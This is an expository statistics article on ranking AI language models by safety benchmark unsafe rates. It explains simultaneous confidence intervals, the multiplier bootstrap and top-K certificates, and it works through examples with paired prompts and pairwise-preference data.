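# Simultaneous bootstrap confidence sets for ranking AI models across safety categories

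## Why a table of safety scores does not show which models are in the top K

Developers and outside testers measure the safety of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, by sending them prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and counting the unsafe responses. They usually sort the prompts into categories, such as self-harm, hate or cyberattacks, and publish a table of each model's unsafe rate in each category, which is the share of prompts on which a human or automated judge finds the response unsafe. Readers often want to know which K models are safest in a category that matters to them, where K might be three or five. A simultaneous confidence set for ranks is a statistical method for answering this from limited data. It gives each model a range of possible ranks in each category and keeps the chance that at least one of these ranges is wrong below a chosen level, usually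 5%. The method uses a simulation called the bootstrap to set how wide the ranges must be.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) lists unsafe rates for eleven models. In its child-safety category, on prompts without an added attack, the rates from lowest to highest are 1.2, 1.2, 1.8, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 4.3, 6.1, 17.1, 17.7 and 22.6%. Two models tie for the lowest rate and two for the next, so the table does not determine which model is third safest. A larger problem is that very few responses separate the leading models. The printed rates are consistent with a category of 164 prompts, on which 1.2% means two unsafe responses and 1.8% means three. Two more unsafe responses would have dropped either of the leading models out of the first three. In contrast, no sensible allowance for chance would put the models above 17% among the safest three. A useful method has to distinguish models whose place in the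 top three is uncertain from models that clearly don't belong there.

### Two kinds of data

In most safety benchmarks, every model answers the same prompts and a judge marks each response safe or unsafe. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), six models answered the same 600 prompts, and annotators labelled each response separately for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Each prompt therefore yields one verdict per model, and verdicts on the same prompt tend to be correlated across models. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports seven models' responses to 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful response on 509 of them, and all seven did so on 18. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and the other four models did not. No model gave a harmful response to the remaining 5,491 prompts, so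 those prompts do not help distinguish the models.

The quantity of interest is a model's true unsafe rate, which can mean two things. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) distinguishes a model's average over one fixed benchmark from its expected score on prompts drawn from a wider population. The fixed-benchmark average is known once every prompt has been run and scored. Statistical uncertainty about a finished table is therefore about the expected score on the wider population, which the benchmark's prompts are supposed to sample.

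Arena platforms collect pairwise preferences instead. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the best-known one: a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better. Each vote involves only two models, so turning votes into a ranking takes a further assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each AI model $i$ a score $\theta_{t,i}$ in category $t$ and sets

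$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ in category } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{t,i}-\theta_{t,j})}}.$$

Two models with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a model whose score is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding the same number to every model's score in a category changes no prediction.

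*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) develops a simultaneous ranking method for preference data. Its real-world example uses 81,150 votes on 30 models in 10 categories, including mathematics. None of this is safety data, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their platform measures helpfulness and overlooks safety. Using the method on a safety benchmark means applying it to data with a different structure.

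### Ranks, ties and the top K

The definition of a rank is the same for both. Call the true difference between two models' scores in a category their score gap, and write $\delta_t(\ell,m)$ for the gap by which model $\ell$ is better than model $m$. With unsafe rates that is $m$'s rate minus $\ell$'s; with Bradley-Terry-Luce scores it is $\theta_{t,\ell}-\theta_{t,m}$. Then

$$\text{rank}_t(m) = 1 + \#\{\ell \neq m : \delta_t(\ell,m) > 0\},$$

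one plus the number of models that are truly better. Rank 1 is best, and the top-K set holds the models with rank K or less. The formula uses the sign of each gap and ignores its size. That makes ranks jumpy: as Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out, a small error in an estimated score can change the whole order.

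The top K needs a convention for ties. Suppose four models have true unsafe rates of 1, 2, 2 and 5%. Their ranks are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the "top two" has three members. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, accept the larger set. Li and colleagues break exact ties by an arbitrary fixed order of the models, so that the set always has K members. They then certify each model in each category as in the top K, not in the top K, or unresolved. A correct interval for a gap of exactly zero contains zero, so it cannot show that either tied model ranks above the other, and both are unresolved under either convention.

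A top-K place is also relative, so certifying it does not show that a model is safe enough. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions, scored with its own protocol, rates 97.4% of responses unsafe, while JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT average about 20%. Three models would still rank as the safest on ForbiddenQuestions, even though nearly all responses there are rated unsafe. Conversely, a model that fails on 3.0% of child-safety prompts may be adequate for a given use although it ranks sixth. A new entrant can also push a model out of the top K without any change in that model's behaviour. To decide whether a model is safe enough, someone has to compare its unsafe rate with a threshold. Preference scores cannot be used for this because they have no zero point.

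*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) partly addresses the problem of trivial differences by counting one model as better only if its lead exceeds a margin fixed in advance, such as two percentage points. With that margin, the six lowest child-safety rates above would all count as equivalent if they were the true rates.

### Why separate error bars fail

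Careful authors report error bars. For example, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* gives a 95% interval for each rate. These intervals are pointwise, which means that each one covers its own true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The 95% does not apply to all the intervals in the table jointly, but a ranking is only reliable if many of them are right at the same time.

The table that Li and colleagues analysed has thirty models and ten categories, which gives 435 pairs of models and 4,350 score gaps. If an analyst computes a pointwise 95% interval for every gap and declares a winner wherever the interval excludes zero, each gap between equal models has a 5% chance of a false declaration. If all the models are equal, the expected number of false declarations is therefore 217.5, or about 22 per category. If the models differ by minute amounts, about half of those declarations will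 name the better model, and about 109 will name the worse one. Correlation between the errors does not change these expected counts, but it affects whether the wrong declarations are spread evenly across studies or concentrated in some of them.

Widely separated models would produce far fewer errors, but models sometimes score close together. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and found almost no significant differences between them in virology. Even one wrong sign next to the boundary between places K and K+1 can produce a false certificate.

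Some leaderboards derive ranks from each model's own confidence interval, without computing intervals for the differences between models' scores. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publishes a "rank spread" for every model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own. In LMArena's example, four models could rank first.

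Under this rule, if two models have equally precise and independent estimates, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimated gap reaches about 2.8 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. If the models are equal, this happens with a probability of about 0.6%, which over 435 pairs of equal models still makes 2.4 expected false separations per category. The rule also wastes information when models answer the same prompts. A hard prompt tends to make several models fail at once, so part of the error cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from another's, and separate error bars cannot reflect that. Avelar Menendez and colleagues conclude that intervals for individual scores are generally not a valid basis for ranks, because the result may be too cautious or fall short of its stated coverage, depending on the true scores. They build their intervals for the differences instead.

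Statisticians describe the stronger requirement in two equivalent ways. The family of claims is the set of all score gaps whose signs must be right together for the published statement to hold. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false claim anywhere in that family. To hold it at 5%, an analyst can construct simultaneous intervals. For pointwise intervals $I_j$ around gaps $\delta_j$, the promise is

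$$P(\delta_j \in I_j) \geq 0.95 \quad \text{for each } j \text{ separately},$$

and for simultaneous intervals it is

$$P(\delta_j \in I_j \text{ for every } j \text{ in the family}) \geq 0.95.$$

When every interval contains its true gap, every sign the analyst reads from the intervals is correct, and so is every rank range and certificate computed from those signs. Correcting the intervals so that they all cover their gaps simultaneously makes them wider. Chiang and colleagues wrote that their approximate rankings technically require such a correction, but because of the added width they showed corrected and uncorrected versions side by side.

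### From gap intervals to a range of ranks

Getting from intervals to ranks only takes counting. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with five commuting zones, which are areas of the United States, ranked by upward mobility between generations, where a higher score is better.

Trenton ranks third of the five models by its estimate. Its estimated gaps are −0.175 to Linton, −0.010 to Gordon, +0.020 to Jordan and +0.102 to Albany. The simultaneous 95% interval for the gap is entirely below zero for Linton and entirely above zero for Albany, so Trenton ranks below Linton and above Albany. The intervals for Gordon and Jordan include zero, so they don't determine whether Trenton ranks above or below those models. With one model shown to be better and one worse, Trenton's rank is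 at best 1 + 1 = 2 and at worst 5 − 1 = 4. In general, if $A$ of the other models are shown to be better and $B$ worse, out of $M$ models in total, the rank is between $1+A$ and $M-B$.

| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | Zones shown to be better | Zones shown to be worse | 95% rank range | Verdict for K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 0 | 4 | 1 | in the top 3 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 | 2–4 | unresolved |
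| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 | 2–4 | unresolved |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 1 | 0 | 2–5 | unresolved |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 3 | 0 | 4–5 | not in the top 3 |

Linton, Gordon and Trenton have the three highest estimates, but the data support only Linton's place in the top three. Jordan's estimate is well above Albany's, but its standard error is so large that Jordan could rank anywhere from second place to last place. The rank of a language model with few votes or few test prompts is similarly uncertain.

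### Which question the intervals must answer

Mogstad and colleagues distinguish three questions about a ranking, each of which requires its own family of claims. One is where a single model ranks, when that model was chosen before looking at the results. With 30 models, this involves the score gaps between that model and the other 29, or 290 gaps across ten categories. Another is where every model ranks. All the ranks must then be right at once, which involves the gaps between every pair of models, 435 per category and 4,350 for the full table. A larger family generally needs wider intervals, although in the five-zone example the rank ranges were the same for both questions.

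A reader who picks out the leader in a table and then looks at its rank range is using the same data to choose the model and to estimate its rank. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that ranges valid for each model separately do not remain valid after such a selection, whereas simultaneous ranges do, whichever models the reader picks. Readers of a public safety table are likely to pick models this way, so its rank ranges should hold simultaneously for all the models.

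Mogstad and colleagues identify the models that cannot be ruled out of the top K by constructing a set that contains every true top-K member with 95% probability. In their example, only Linton could be the best zone, but four of the five zones could be among the best two. Membership in this set is weak evidence that a model is in the top K. Jordan is included largely because its estimate is so imprecise, and a barely tested AI model would be included for the same reason. The set suits a buyer who wants a shortlist that omits none of the safest models. A buyer who wants assurance that a particular model is among the safest K needs the certificate, which depends on the width of the simultaneous intervals. The multiplier bootstrap determines that width by simulating the largest error in the whole family.

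## How the multiplier bootstrap turns score gaps into certificates

Every estimated score gap misses its true value by some amount. Divide each miss by the standard error of its gap, and let $T$ be the largest absolute result in the family of claims:

$$T=\max_j \frac{|\hat\delta_j-\delta_j|}{\widehat{se}_j}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the gaps and a hat marks an estimate. Suppose an analyst knew the value $c$ that $T$ exceeds in only 5% of studies. The intervals $\hat\delta_j \pm c\,\widehat{se}_j$ all contain their true gaps exactly when $T \le c$, which happens in 95% of studies. This $c$ is the critical value, the number of standard errors by which an estimated gap must differ from zero before the analyst certifies its sign. It is 1.96 for a single gap and larger for a family, by an amount that depends on the number of gaps and how strongly their errors are correlated.

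The analyst can't observe $T$, because it contains the true gaps, and has only one study. The multiplier bootstrap simulates $T$ from that study's data. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) gives the theory for the largest of many averages, including cases with far more averages than observations. Such cases matter for safety tables, where a few hundred prompts can yield thousands of gaps. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to ranks, and Li and colleagues extended it to ranks in many categories at once.

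### Influence values when models answer the same prompts

In an invented example that illustrates the whole procedure, four models, W, X, Y and Z, answer the same 500 prompts in one category, and a reader wants to know which two are safest. A judge marks 15, 21, 32 and 40 of their responses unsafe, respectively, so their estimated unsafe rates are 3.0%, 4.2%, 6.4% and 8.0%. W and X have the lowest estimated rates.

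Y failed on 18 prompts that X handled safely, and X failed on 7 that Y handled safely. These 25 prompts are discordant. The two models received the same verdict on the other 475. We code an unsafe response as 1 and a safe one as 0, and subtract X's outcome from Y's on each prompt. The paired difference is +1 on 18 prompts, −1 on 7 and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 11/500, so X leads by an estimated 2.2 percentage points.

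The influence value of a prompt is its contribution to the error of an estimated gap. For shared prompts it is just the paired difference minus the mean difference:

$$\hat\phi_i(X,Y) = (y_{i,Y}-y_{i,X})-\hat\delta(X,Y),$$

where $y_{i,m}$ is model $m$'s outcome on prompt $i$. In the example it takes three values: 0.978 where only Y failed, −1.022 where only X failed, and −0.022 everywhere else. The standard error follows from the squares of these values:

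$$\widehat{se}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\phi_i^2}.$$

The standard error of the gap is 1.0 percentage point. Almost all of it comes from the 25 discordant prompts, on which only one model failed, and the 14 prompts that both models failed contribute almost nothing. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two models' separate standard errors would give 1.4 points.

Neuhof and Benjamini start from the same paired differences in their study of the MMLU knowledge test. Their approach differs only in the calibration, which uses a t-test on each pair of models and Holm's correction.

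### Simulating the largest error

With the influence values in hand, the multiplier bootstrap runs as follows.

1. Estimate every gap in the family and compute the influence value of every prompt for every gap. The result is a table with one row per prompt and one column per gap, here 500 rows and 6 columns.
2. Compute the standard error of each gap from its column.
3. Draw one random number $\xi_i$ for each prompt from the standard normal distribution. These are the multipliers.
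4. For each gap, multiply every influence value by the multiplier of its prompt, add up the products and standardise the sum:

$$Z_j^*=\frac{1}{n\,\widehat{se}_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,\hat\phi_{ij}.$$

5. Record the largest absolute value among the $Z_j^*$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times with new multipliers and the same data. The critical value $c$ is the 95% quantile of the recorded maxima, the value that only 5% of them exceed.
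7. Form the interval $\hat\delta_j \pm c\,\widehat{se}_j$ for every gap.

Each $Z_j^*$ simulates the error of one estimated gap in a new study, measured in standard errors. The multipliers have mean zero and variance one, so the simulated errors average zero and have the right spread. The more familiar bootstrap resamples whole prompts with replacement. Chernozhukov and colleagues showed that the two methods give equivalent results for large samples.

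Suppose that in one draw the weighted sums give simulated errors of +0.6 points in W's unsafe rate, −0.9 in X's, +0.2 in Y's and −0.1 in Z's. The errors in the six gaps are the differences between these four numbers. The largest in absolute value is 1.5 points, between W and X. All six standard errors round to 1.0 point, so the analyst records 1.5 and draws again.

The number of bootstrap draws slightly affects the critical value. Fan and colleagues used 300 to 500 draws in their simulations. With 500 draws, random simulation error moves the critical value in this example by roughly 0.07 either way. With 10,000 draws, the error is below 0.02, and the extra computation is trivial for a family of this size.

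### Why all gaps must share the same multipliers

The step that is easiest to get wrong is step 4. The number $\xi_i$ belongs to the prompt, and it has to multiply that prompt's influence values in every column. Given the data, the covariance between two simulated errors is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z_j^*,Z_k^*)=\frac{1}{n^2\,\widehat{se}_j\,\widehat{se}_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\phi_{ij}\,\hat\phi_{ik},$$

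which is the estimated correlation between the two gap estimates. If a program drew a separate multiplier for each prompt and each gap, the products of different multipliers would average out to zero and every correlation would disappear. The simulation would then produce errors that cannot occur. W's lead over Y is always its lead over X plus X's lead over Y, and the errors in the three estimates obey the same sum. Independent draws break it.

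Li and colleagues warn that separate multipliers would generally invalidate the calibration, because they ignore the correlation between gaps. For two-sided intervals, this can only make the critical value too large, by Šidák's inequality for normal variables. In the four-model example, it gives 2.63 instead of the correct 2.57. The excess grows when gaps nearly duplicate each other. If the benchmark lists its category twice under two names, with identical prompts and verdicts, there are twelve gaps instead of six, but the largest error is the same. Shared multipliers therefore leave the critical value at 2.57, while separate multipliers raise it to 2.86 because they make the copied gaps vary independently. For one-sided intervals, separate multipliers can also make the intervals too narrow.

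Another way to keep the correlations is to estimate the covariance matrix and then simulate normal errors from it. Chetverikov and colleagues do this in their software, and Avelar Menendez and colleagues do it for preference votes. This method and the multiplier bootstrap simulate from the same distribution when they use the same influence values. The multiplier bootstrap is convenient for large families of gaps because it never forms the covariance matrix. With 30 models and ten categories, there are 4,350 gaps, and their covariance matrix has almost 19 million entries. The matrix is also singular, because the 435 gaps within a category are all combinations of 29 of them, but this causes no problem for the multiplier bootstrap.

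The choice of what counts as one observation matters more. The multipliers are independent, so each should belong to a unit that the analyst can treat as an independent draw from the population of interest. Neuhof and Benjamini had 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, with each question in 100 wordings. When they treated each of the 570,000 combinations as a separate observation, the models separated clearly. When they averaged within subjects and used the 57 subjects as the observations, the rank ranges overlapped, and three models could have held fourth place. Both analyses gave the same average gap between any two models. Only the estimated error differed, because the first analysis supports claims about that particular set of questions and wordings, while the second supports claims about new subjects.

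The analyst builds this choice into the bootstrap by deciding which rows share a multiplier. If the claim is about new questions, all wordings of a question share a multiplier. If annotators label each response for several kinds of harm, as in the four-category study of 600 prompts described above, each prompt keeps the same multiplier in every category. If each category has its own prompts, a prompt's influence values are zero for gaps in the other categories, and errors in different categories are independent.

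### From intervals to certificates

In the example, the critical value can be found without simulation. When all six gaps have the same standard error, two gaps that share a model have a correlation of one half, up to sign, and two that share none have a correlation of zero. Tables of Tukey's studentized range cover this pattern and give a critical value of $3.63/\sqrt{2}=2.57$. The intervals below treat each standard error as exactly 1.0 point. A positive gap means that the first model is safer.

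| Pair | Prompts only the first failed | Prompts only the second failed | Estimated gap (points) | Pointwise interval (1.96) | Simultaneous interval (2.57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 10 | 16 | 1.2 | −0.8 to 3.2 | −1.4 to 3.8 |
| W, Y | 4 | 21 | 3.4 | 1.4 to 5.4 | 0.8 to 6.0 |
| W, Z | 1 | 26 | 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 2.4 to 7.6 |
| X, Y | 7 | 18 | 2.2 | 0.2 to 4.2 | −0.4 to 4.8 |
| X, Z | 3 | 22 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 1.2 to 6.4 |
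| Y, Z | 9 | 17 | 1.6 | −0.4 to 3.6 | −1.0 to 4.2 |

The last step applies the counting rule from the commuting-zone example. In a field of $d$ models, a model with $A$ rivals shown to be better and $B$ shown to be worse has a rank in $[1+A,\; d-B]$. If $d-B\le K$, even the worst rank in this range is within the top $K$, so the model gets a certificate of membership. If $1+A>K$, even the best rank is outside the top $K$, so the model gets a certificate of exclusion. Otherwise, the model is unresolved.

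| Model | Rank range at 1.96 | Verdict for K = 2 | Rank range at 2.57 | Verdict for K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1–2 | in the top 2 | 1–2 | in the top 2 |
| X | 1–2 | in the top 2 | 1–3 | unresolved |
| Y | 3–4 | not in the top 2 | 2–4 | unresolved |
| Z | 3–4 | not in the top 2 | 3–4 | not in the top 2 |

With pointwise intervals, the analyst would classify every model, with W and X in the top two and Y and Z outside it. With the simultaneous critical value, only the gap between X and Y changes, and its sign is no longer established. X and Y both lose their certificates because they rank second and third, so each needs the sign of that gap. W keeps its certificate even though its lead over X is not established, because the order within the top two doesn't affect membership.

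The lost certificates may well have been true, but the procedure that produced them makes too many errors. If four models had equal true rates and this pattern of errors, intervals at 1.96 would produce at least one false winner in about 20% of studies. Chetverikov and colleagues mention a refinement that sets aside the gaps already certified and recalibrates for the rest. Here it would lower the critical value to about 2.4, but X's lead over Y, at 2.2 standard errors, would still fall short.

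### Inner and outer sets

The certificates also give a statement about the top-K set as a whole. Li and colleagues define an inner set, which holds every model with at least $d-K$ rivals certified below it, and an outer set, which holds every model with fewer than $K$ rivals certified above it. When all the intervals cover their true gaps,

$$\text{inner set}\subseteq\text{true top-}K\text{ set}\subseteq\text{outer set}.$$

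The inner set contains the certified members. The outer set contains every model without a certificate of exclusion, so the unresolved models are those in the outer set but not the inner one. In the example, the inner set is {W} and the outer set is {W, X, Y}, so the true top two must be either W and X or W and Y. This rules out four of the six possible pairs.

Neither set can contradict the order of the estimates, though the procedure withholds claims that a plain leaderboard would make. With four models and K = 2, a model ranked third by its estimate has at most one rival below it, so it can never enter the inner set, and a model ranked second can never drop out of the outer set.

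Fan and colleagues build the outer set separately, from one-sided intervals, and illustrate it with ratings of 100 jokes. To contain the five funniest jokes with high probability, the set has to include the top nine by estimate. They also test whether a single item belongs in the top K by assuming that it does and looking for evidence against it. For the top three, the test rejects the seventh joke and all those below it, which leaves six candidates for three places.

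The guarantee covers the signs of all the gaps together, so the same intervals work for every K, and a reader can try several values without further correction. In the example, for K = 3, W and X are certified members and Y and Z are unresolved. For K = 1, Y and Z are ruled out, and W and X are unresolved. Enlarging the family from one category to all of them changes only step 5, where the maximum runs over more gaps, while the estimates and standard errors stay the same.

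### Influence values from pairwise votes

With arena data there are no shared prompts to subtract. The scores come from fitting the Bradley-Terry-Luce model to votes, and the influence value of a vote has to describe how that vote moves the fit. For a single category fitted by maximum likelihood, Fan and colleagues use an approximation that is easy to read:

$$\hat\theta_m-\theta_m\approx\frac{\sum (\text{outcome}-p)}{\sum p(1-p)}.$$

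Both sums run over the votes that involve model $m$. The outcome is 1 if $m$ won and 0 if it lost, and $p$ is the probability that $m$ wins under the statistical model. An upset contributes more to the numerator than an expected result does. For example, a win adds 0.9 when $p=0.1$ but only 0.1 when $p=0.9$. The denominator measures information. An evenly matched vote adds 0.25, while a vote at $p=0.9$ adds only 0.09 because its result was easier to predict. The influence value for a score gap is the difference between the two models' terms, with estimated probabilities in place of the true ones.

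The rest of the simulation is the same as before, with votes in place of prompts. Fan and colleagues assume that the data arrive in rounds, each containing every selected comparison once, and give each round its own multiplier. Arena visitors vote one at a time, so Li and colleagues give each vote its own multiplier.

The difficulty is the number of votes. The 81,150 votes that Li and colleagues analysed come to fewer than 19, on average, for each pair of models in each category. They therefore pool information across categories through the low-rank assumption, which says that a few shared factors explain all the scores:

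$$\theta_{t,m}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}a_{t,k}\,l_{m,k}.$$

$l_{m,k}$ measures how much of factor $k$ model $m$ has, and $a_{t,k}$ measures how much that factor raises scores in category $t$. A factor might correspond to something like reasoning ability or writing style, but the method doesn't label it. With 30 models and ten categories, fitting each category separately requires estimating 290 free parameters, compared with 108 for a model with three factors, the number Li and colleagues chose for these data.

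Their first algorithm estimates the scores. It splits the votes at random into three parts and uses each part for one job.

- **Initial fit.** The first part yields a rough estimate of the whole table of scores. The fit maximises the likelihood of the votes minus a penalty on the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths (singular values) of its factors. The penalty pushes weak factors towards zero. From the result the algorithm keeps the $r$ strongest factors on the category side and limits how far any one category can dominate them.
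- **Refinement by model.** The initial fit is accurate on average over the table, but it can be badly wrong for a few models. The algorithm therefore holds the category factors fixed and uses the second part of the votes to re-estimate each model's $r$ numbers in a small logistic regression. The regression takes the opponent's score from the initial fit, so that a model does not get credit for having faced weak opponents. Afterwards the algorithm recentres the model factors so that the scores in each category sum to zero.
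- **Refinement by category.** With the new model factors fixed, the third part of the votes gives each category's $r$ numbers in another small logistic regression. Multiplying the two sets of factors gives the refined table.

These refined scores are good enough for a leaderboard, but they are not yet suitable for intervals. The penalty and the estimated factors leave errors that do not behave like an average over votes, and influence values can only describe errors that do. The second algorithm removes the main part of these errors with a one-step correction. It divides the votes into folds (six in Li and colleagues' simulations) and fits the scores again for each fold, using only the votes outside it. The votes inside the fold then show where the fit goes wrong:

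$$\hat\delta_j=\hat\delta_j^{\,\text{fit}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{ij}\,(Y_i-\hat p_i).$$

Here $\hat\delta_j^{\,\text{fit}}$ is the gap in fitted scores, averaged over the folds. $Y_i$ is 1 if the first model in vote $i$ won, and $\hat p_i$ is the probability of that win predicted by the fit that did not use vote $i$. If the fit understates a gap, the stronger model wins more often than predicted, and the correction uses the residuals $Y_i-\hat p_i$ to raise the estimate.

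The weights $w_{ij}$ convert residuals into an adjustment of gap $j$. They come from a system of equations much like that of weighted least squares, except that the scores may change only in ways the low-rank structure permits. The weights also depend on how often the platform compares each pair of models in each category, which Li and colleagues take as known from the design. Using separate votes for the fit and the correction, called cross-fitting, keeps the residuals from understating the errors in the fit, because estimated scores match the votes used to estimate them more closely than they match new votes.

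A vote's influence value for gap $j$ is its weighted residual $w_{ij}(Y_i-\hat p_i)$ minus the average weighted residual over all votes. The third algorithm uses the resulting table of 81,150 rows to run the simulation, compute the intervals and count the rivals as described above.

The low-rank structure makes shared multipliers more important. When each category is fit separately, a vote on a mathematics prompt has no influence on a gap in creative writing, but in the low-rank fit it usually has some, because it helps estimate the two models' positions on the common factors. Errors are therefore correlated across categories as well as within them, so a claim about the whole table requires using the same vector of multipliers for all 4,350 gaps.

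The bootstrap does not depend on the low-rank assumption. For comparison, Li and colleagues also run it on separate Bradley-Terry-Luce fits for each category, using ordinary influence values. Pooling categories narrows the intervals but introduces a risk that the simulation does not capture, because the multipliers reproduce only the sampling error in the influence values. If three factors do not describe the true scores, the estimated gaps converge to wrong values, and the intervals shrink around those values as votes accumulate. Paired differences on shared prompts avoid this risk because the estimated gap is a plain average and does not require a model of how categories relate.

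## Theory: what is proved, and under which conditions

The guarantee behind a certificate has two parts. The first is logical and holds for any amount of data. If every gap interval contains its true gap, then every rank range and certificate that the analyst reads from those intervals is correct. The second part is statistical and requires almost all of the assumptions. In the limit of large samples, the multiplier bootstrap makes the intervals wide enough that they all simultaneously contain their true gaps in about 95% of studies.

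### From gap intervals to ranks

Mogstad and colleagues prove the logical part as an inequality. Let $A_m$ be the number of rivals shown to be better than model $m$, $B_m$ the number shown to be worse, and $M$ the number of models. Then

$$P\big(1+A_m\le \text{rank}(m)\le M-B_m \text{ for every } m\big)\;\ge\; P\big(\text{every gap interval contains its true gap}\big).$$

The left side is the counting rule from the commuting-zone example, which cannot fail when all the intervals are correct. The argument doesn't depend on the sample size, a normal distribution or how the analyst obtained the intervals, so it applies to unsafe rates as well as preference scores.

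Rank ranges are correct at least as often as the intervals, and usually more often, because an interval can miss its true gap and still have the right sign. If the true gap is 4 points and the interval runs from 5 to 9, the interval is wrong but the ranking is right. Mogstad and colleagues show that when all the true scores differ, the coverage of the rank ranges rises towards 100% as data accumulate. It stays at exactly 95% only if all the models are tied and a tied model's range has to include every rank that the tie allows. Coverage near 100% in a simulation therefore does not mean that the method is badly calibrated.

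They also require the coverage to be uniform:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\inf_{P}\;P\big(\text{rank}(m)\in R_{n,m}\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Here $R_{n,m}$ is the rank range from $n$ observations, and the infimum takes the worst case over all populations the theory allows, separately at each sample size. A weaker guarantee would fix one population and let the sample grow, so any two models that differ at all would eventually separate and near-ties would drop out of the analysis. Uniform coverage also applies when the gaps between models shrink as the benchmark grows, which is closer to the situation of an analyst whose leading models are hard to tell apart at any practical sample size.

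The guarantee is exact, even in small samples, when the estimates are independent and normally distributed with known standard errors. Under these assumptions, Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) show in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* that Tukey's method for comparing all pairs of means gives simultaneous rank ranges at the stated level. The critical value of 2.57 in the four-model example came from this method. Estimated unsafe rates and preference scores are only approximately normal, and their standard errors are also estimated. A proof for these estimates therefore has to show that the approximations have little effect, even when the analyst looks at the largest of thousands of errors.

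### Errors of direction

The null hypothesis in a traditional test of two models is that their scores are equal. Suppose model X is safer than model Y by a hundredth of a percentage point, but an unlucky sample leads the analyst to reject equality and declare Y safer. Under the traditional definition this is not a false rejection, because the scores do differ, but the resulting ranking puts the two models in the wrong order.

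Mogstad and colleagues require control of the mixed directional family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection or wrong sign in the family. They prove that the rank ranges are all correct with probability at least one minus this rate. Simultaneous intervals control this rate because an interval that contains the true gap and excludes zero has the right sign.

Stepwise refinements set aside the gaps already certified and recalculate the critical value for the rest. Mogstad and colleagues split each question into two one-sided hypotheses, "X is no safer than Y" and "Y is no safer than X". When a test rejects one of them, the procedure drops it and keeps the opposite one in the family. Dropping both would lower the critical value further, but it does not control wrong-sign errors in general. The four-model example has twelve one-sided hypotheses, and the first round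 rejects three, so the second round must still allow for nine.

Al Mohamad and colleagues rejected the best-known stepwise version of Tukey's test because nobody had proved that it protects against getting the sign of a difference wrong. Their replacement satisfies two conditions that together are sufficient for this protection. The critical value never rises as rejections accumulate, and if the procedure had already rejected every false hypothesis, it would have at most a 5% chance of going on to reject a true one. The resulting rank ranges are never wider than those from a single round of testing.

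### Why bootstrapping the ranks fails

A more direct method is to resample the data, rank the models in each resample, and report the middle 95% of each model's simulated ranks, but it fails when models are tied or nearly tied. Mogstad and colleagues give a proof that shows why. The OECD has used a procedure of this kind to report a "range of ranks" for countries in its PISA school tests.

Suppose all the models are equally good, so that each has a true rank of 1, and every estimate has an independent normal error with a standard error of one. The bootstrap draws new estimates centred on the original ones. A one-sided range whose best rank is the 5% quantile of a model's simulated ranks includes rank 1 only if the model comes first in at least 5% of the draws.

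With two models, this happens in exactly 95% of studies, as it should. With thirty, the largest overestimate among the other 29 is about two standard errors on average. The bootstrap treats that error as a real lead and adds fresh noise to every model's estimate. A model comes first in a bootstrap draw only if it beats this overestimated leader and all the others, which happens too rarely. The formula in the proof caps coverage at 61% for thirty tied models, and the actual coverage is lower because the formula accounts only for the comparison with the leader. Coverage falls to zero as the number of models grows.

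More computing time doesn't help, because the problem is which quantity the analyst simulates. A rank jumps when a gap crosses zero, so the distribution of an estimated rank depends heavily on whether the true gap is zero or slightly different from zero. When models are close, the analyst can't tell from the data which is true. The error of an estimated gap, however, has nearly the same distribution whether the true gap is 0 or 0.1 points. The multiplier bootstrap simulates only this error. The analyst then centres the intervals on the estimated gaps and, as the last step, reads the signs of the gaps from the intervals.

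Al Mohamad and colleagues examined a published method meant to correct the rank bootstrap by widening each model's range until the ranges appear to hold jointly. The method estimates joint coverage from the same bootstrap samples, so it has the same fault, and in their simulations its coverage fell below the stated level unless the true scores were very far apart. Another correction replaces the jump in the rank with a smooth curve. This works in principle, but the analyst has to choose how much to smooth, and Mogstad and colleagues describe that choice as delicate.

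### The largest of many averages

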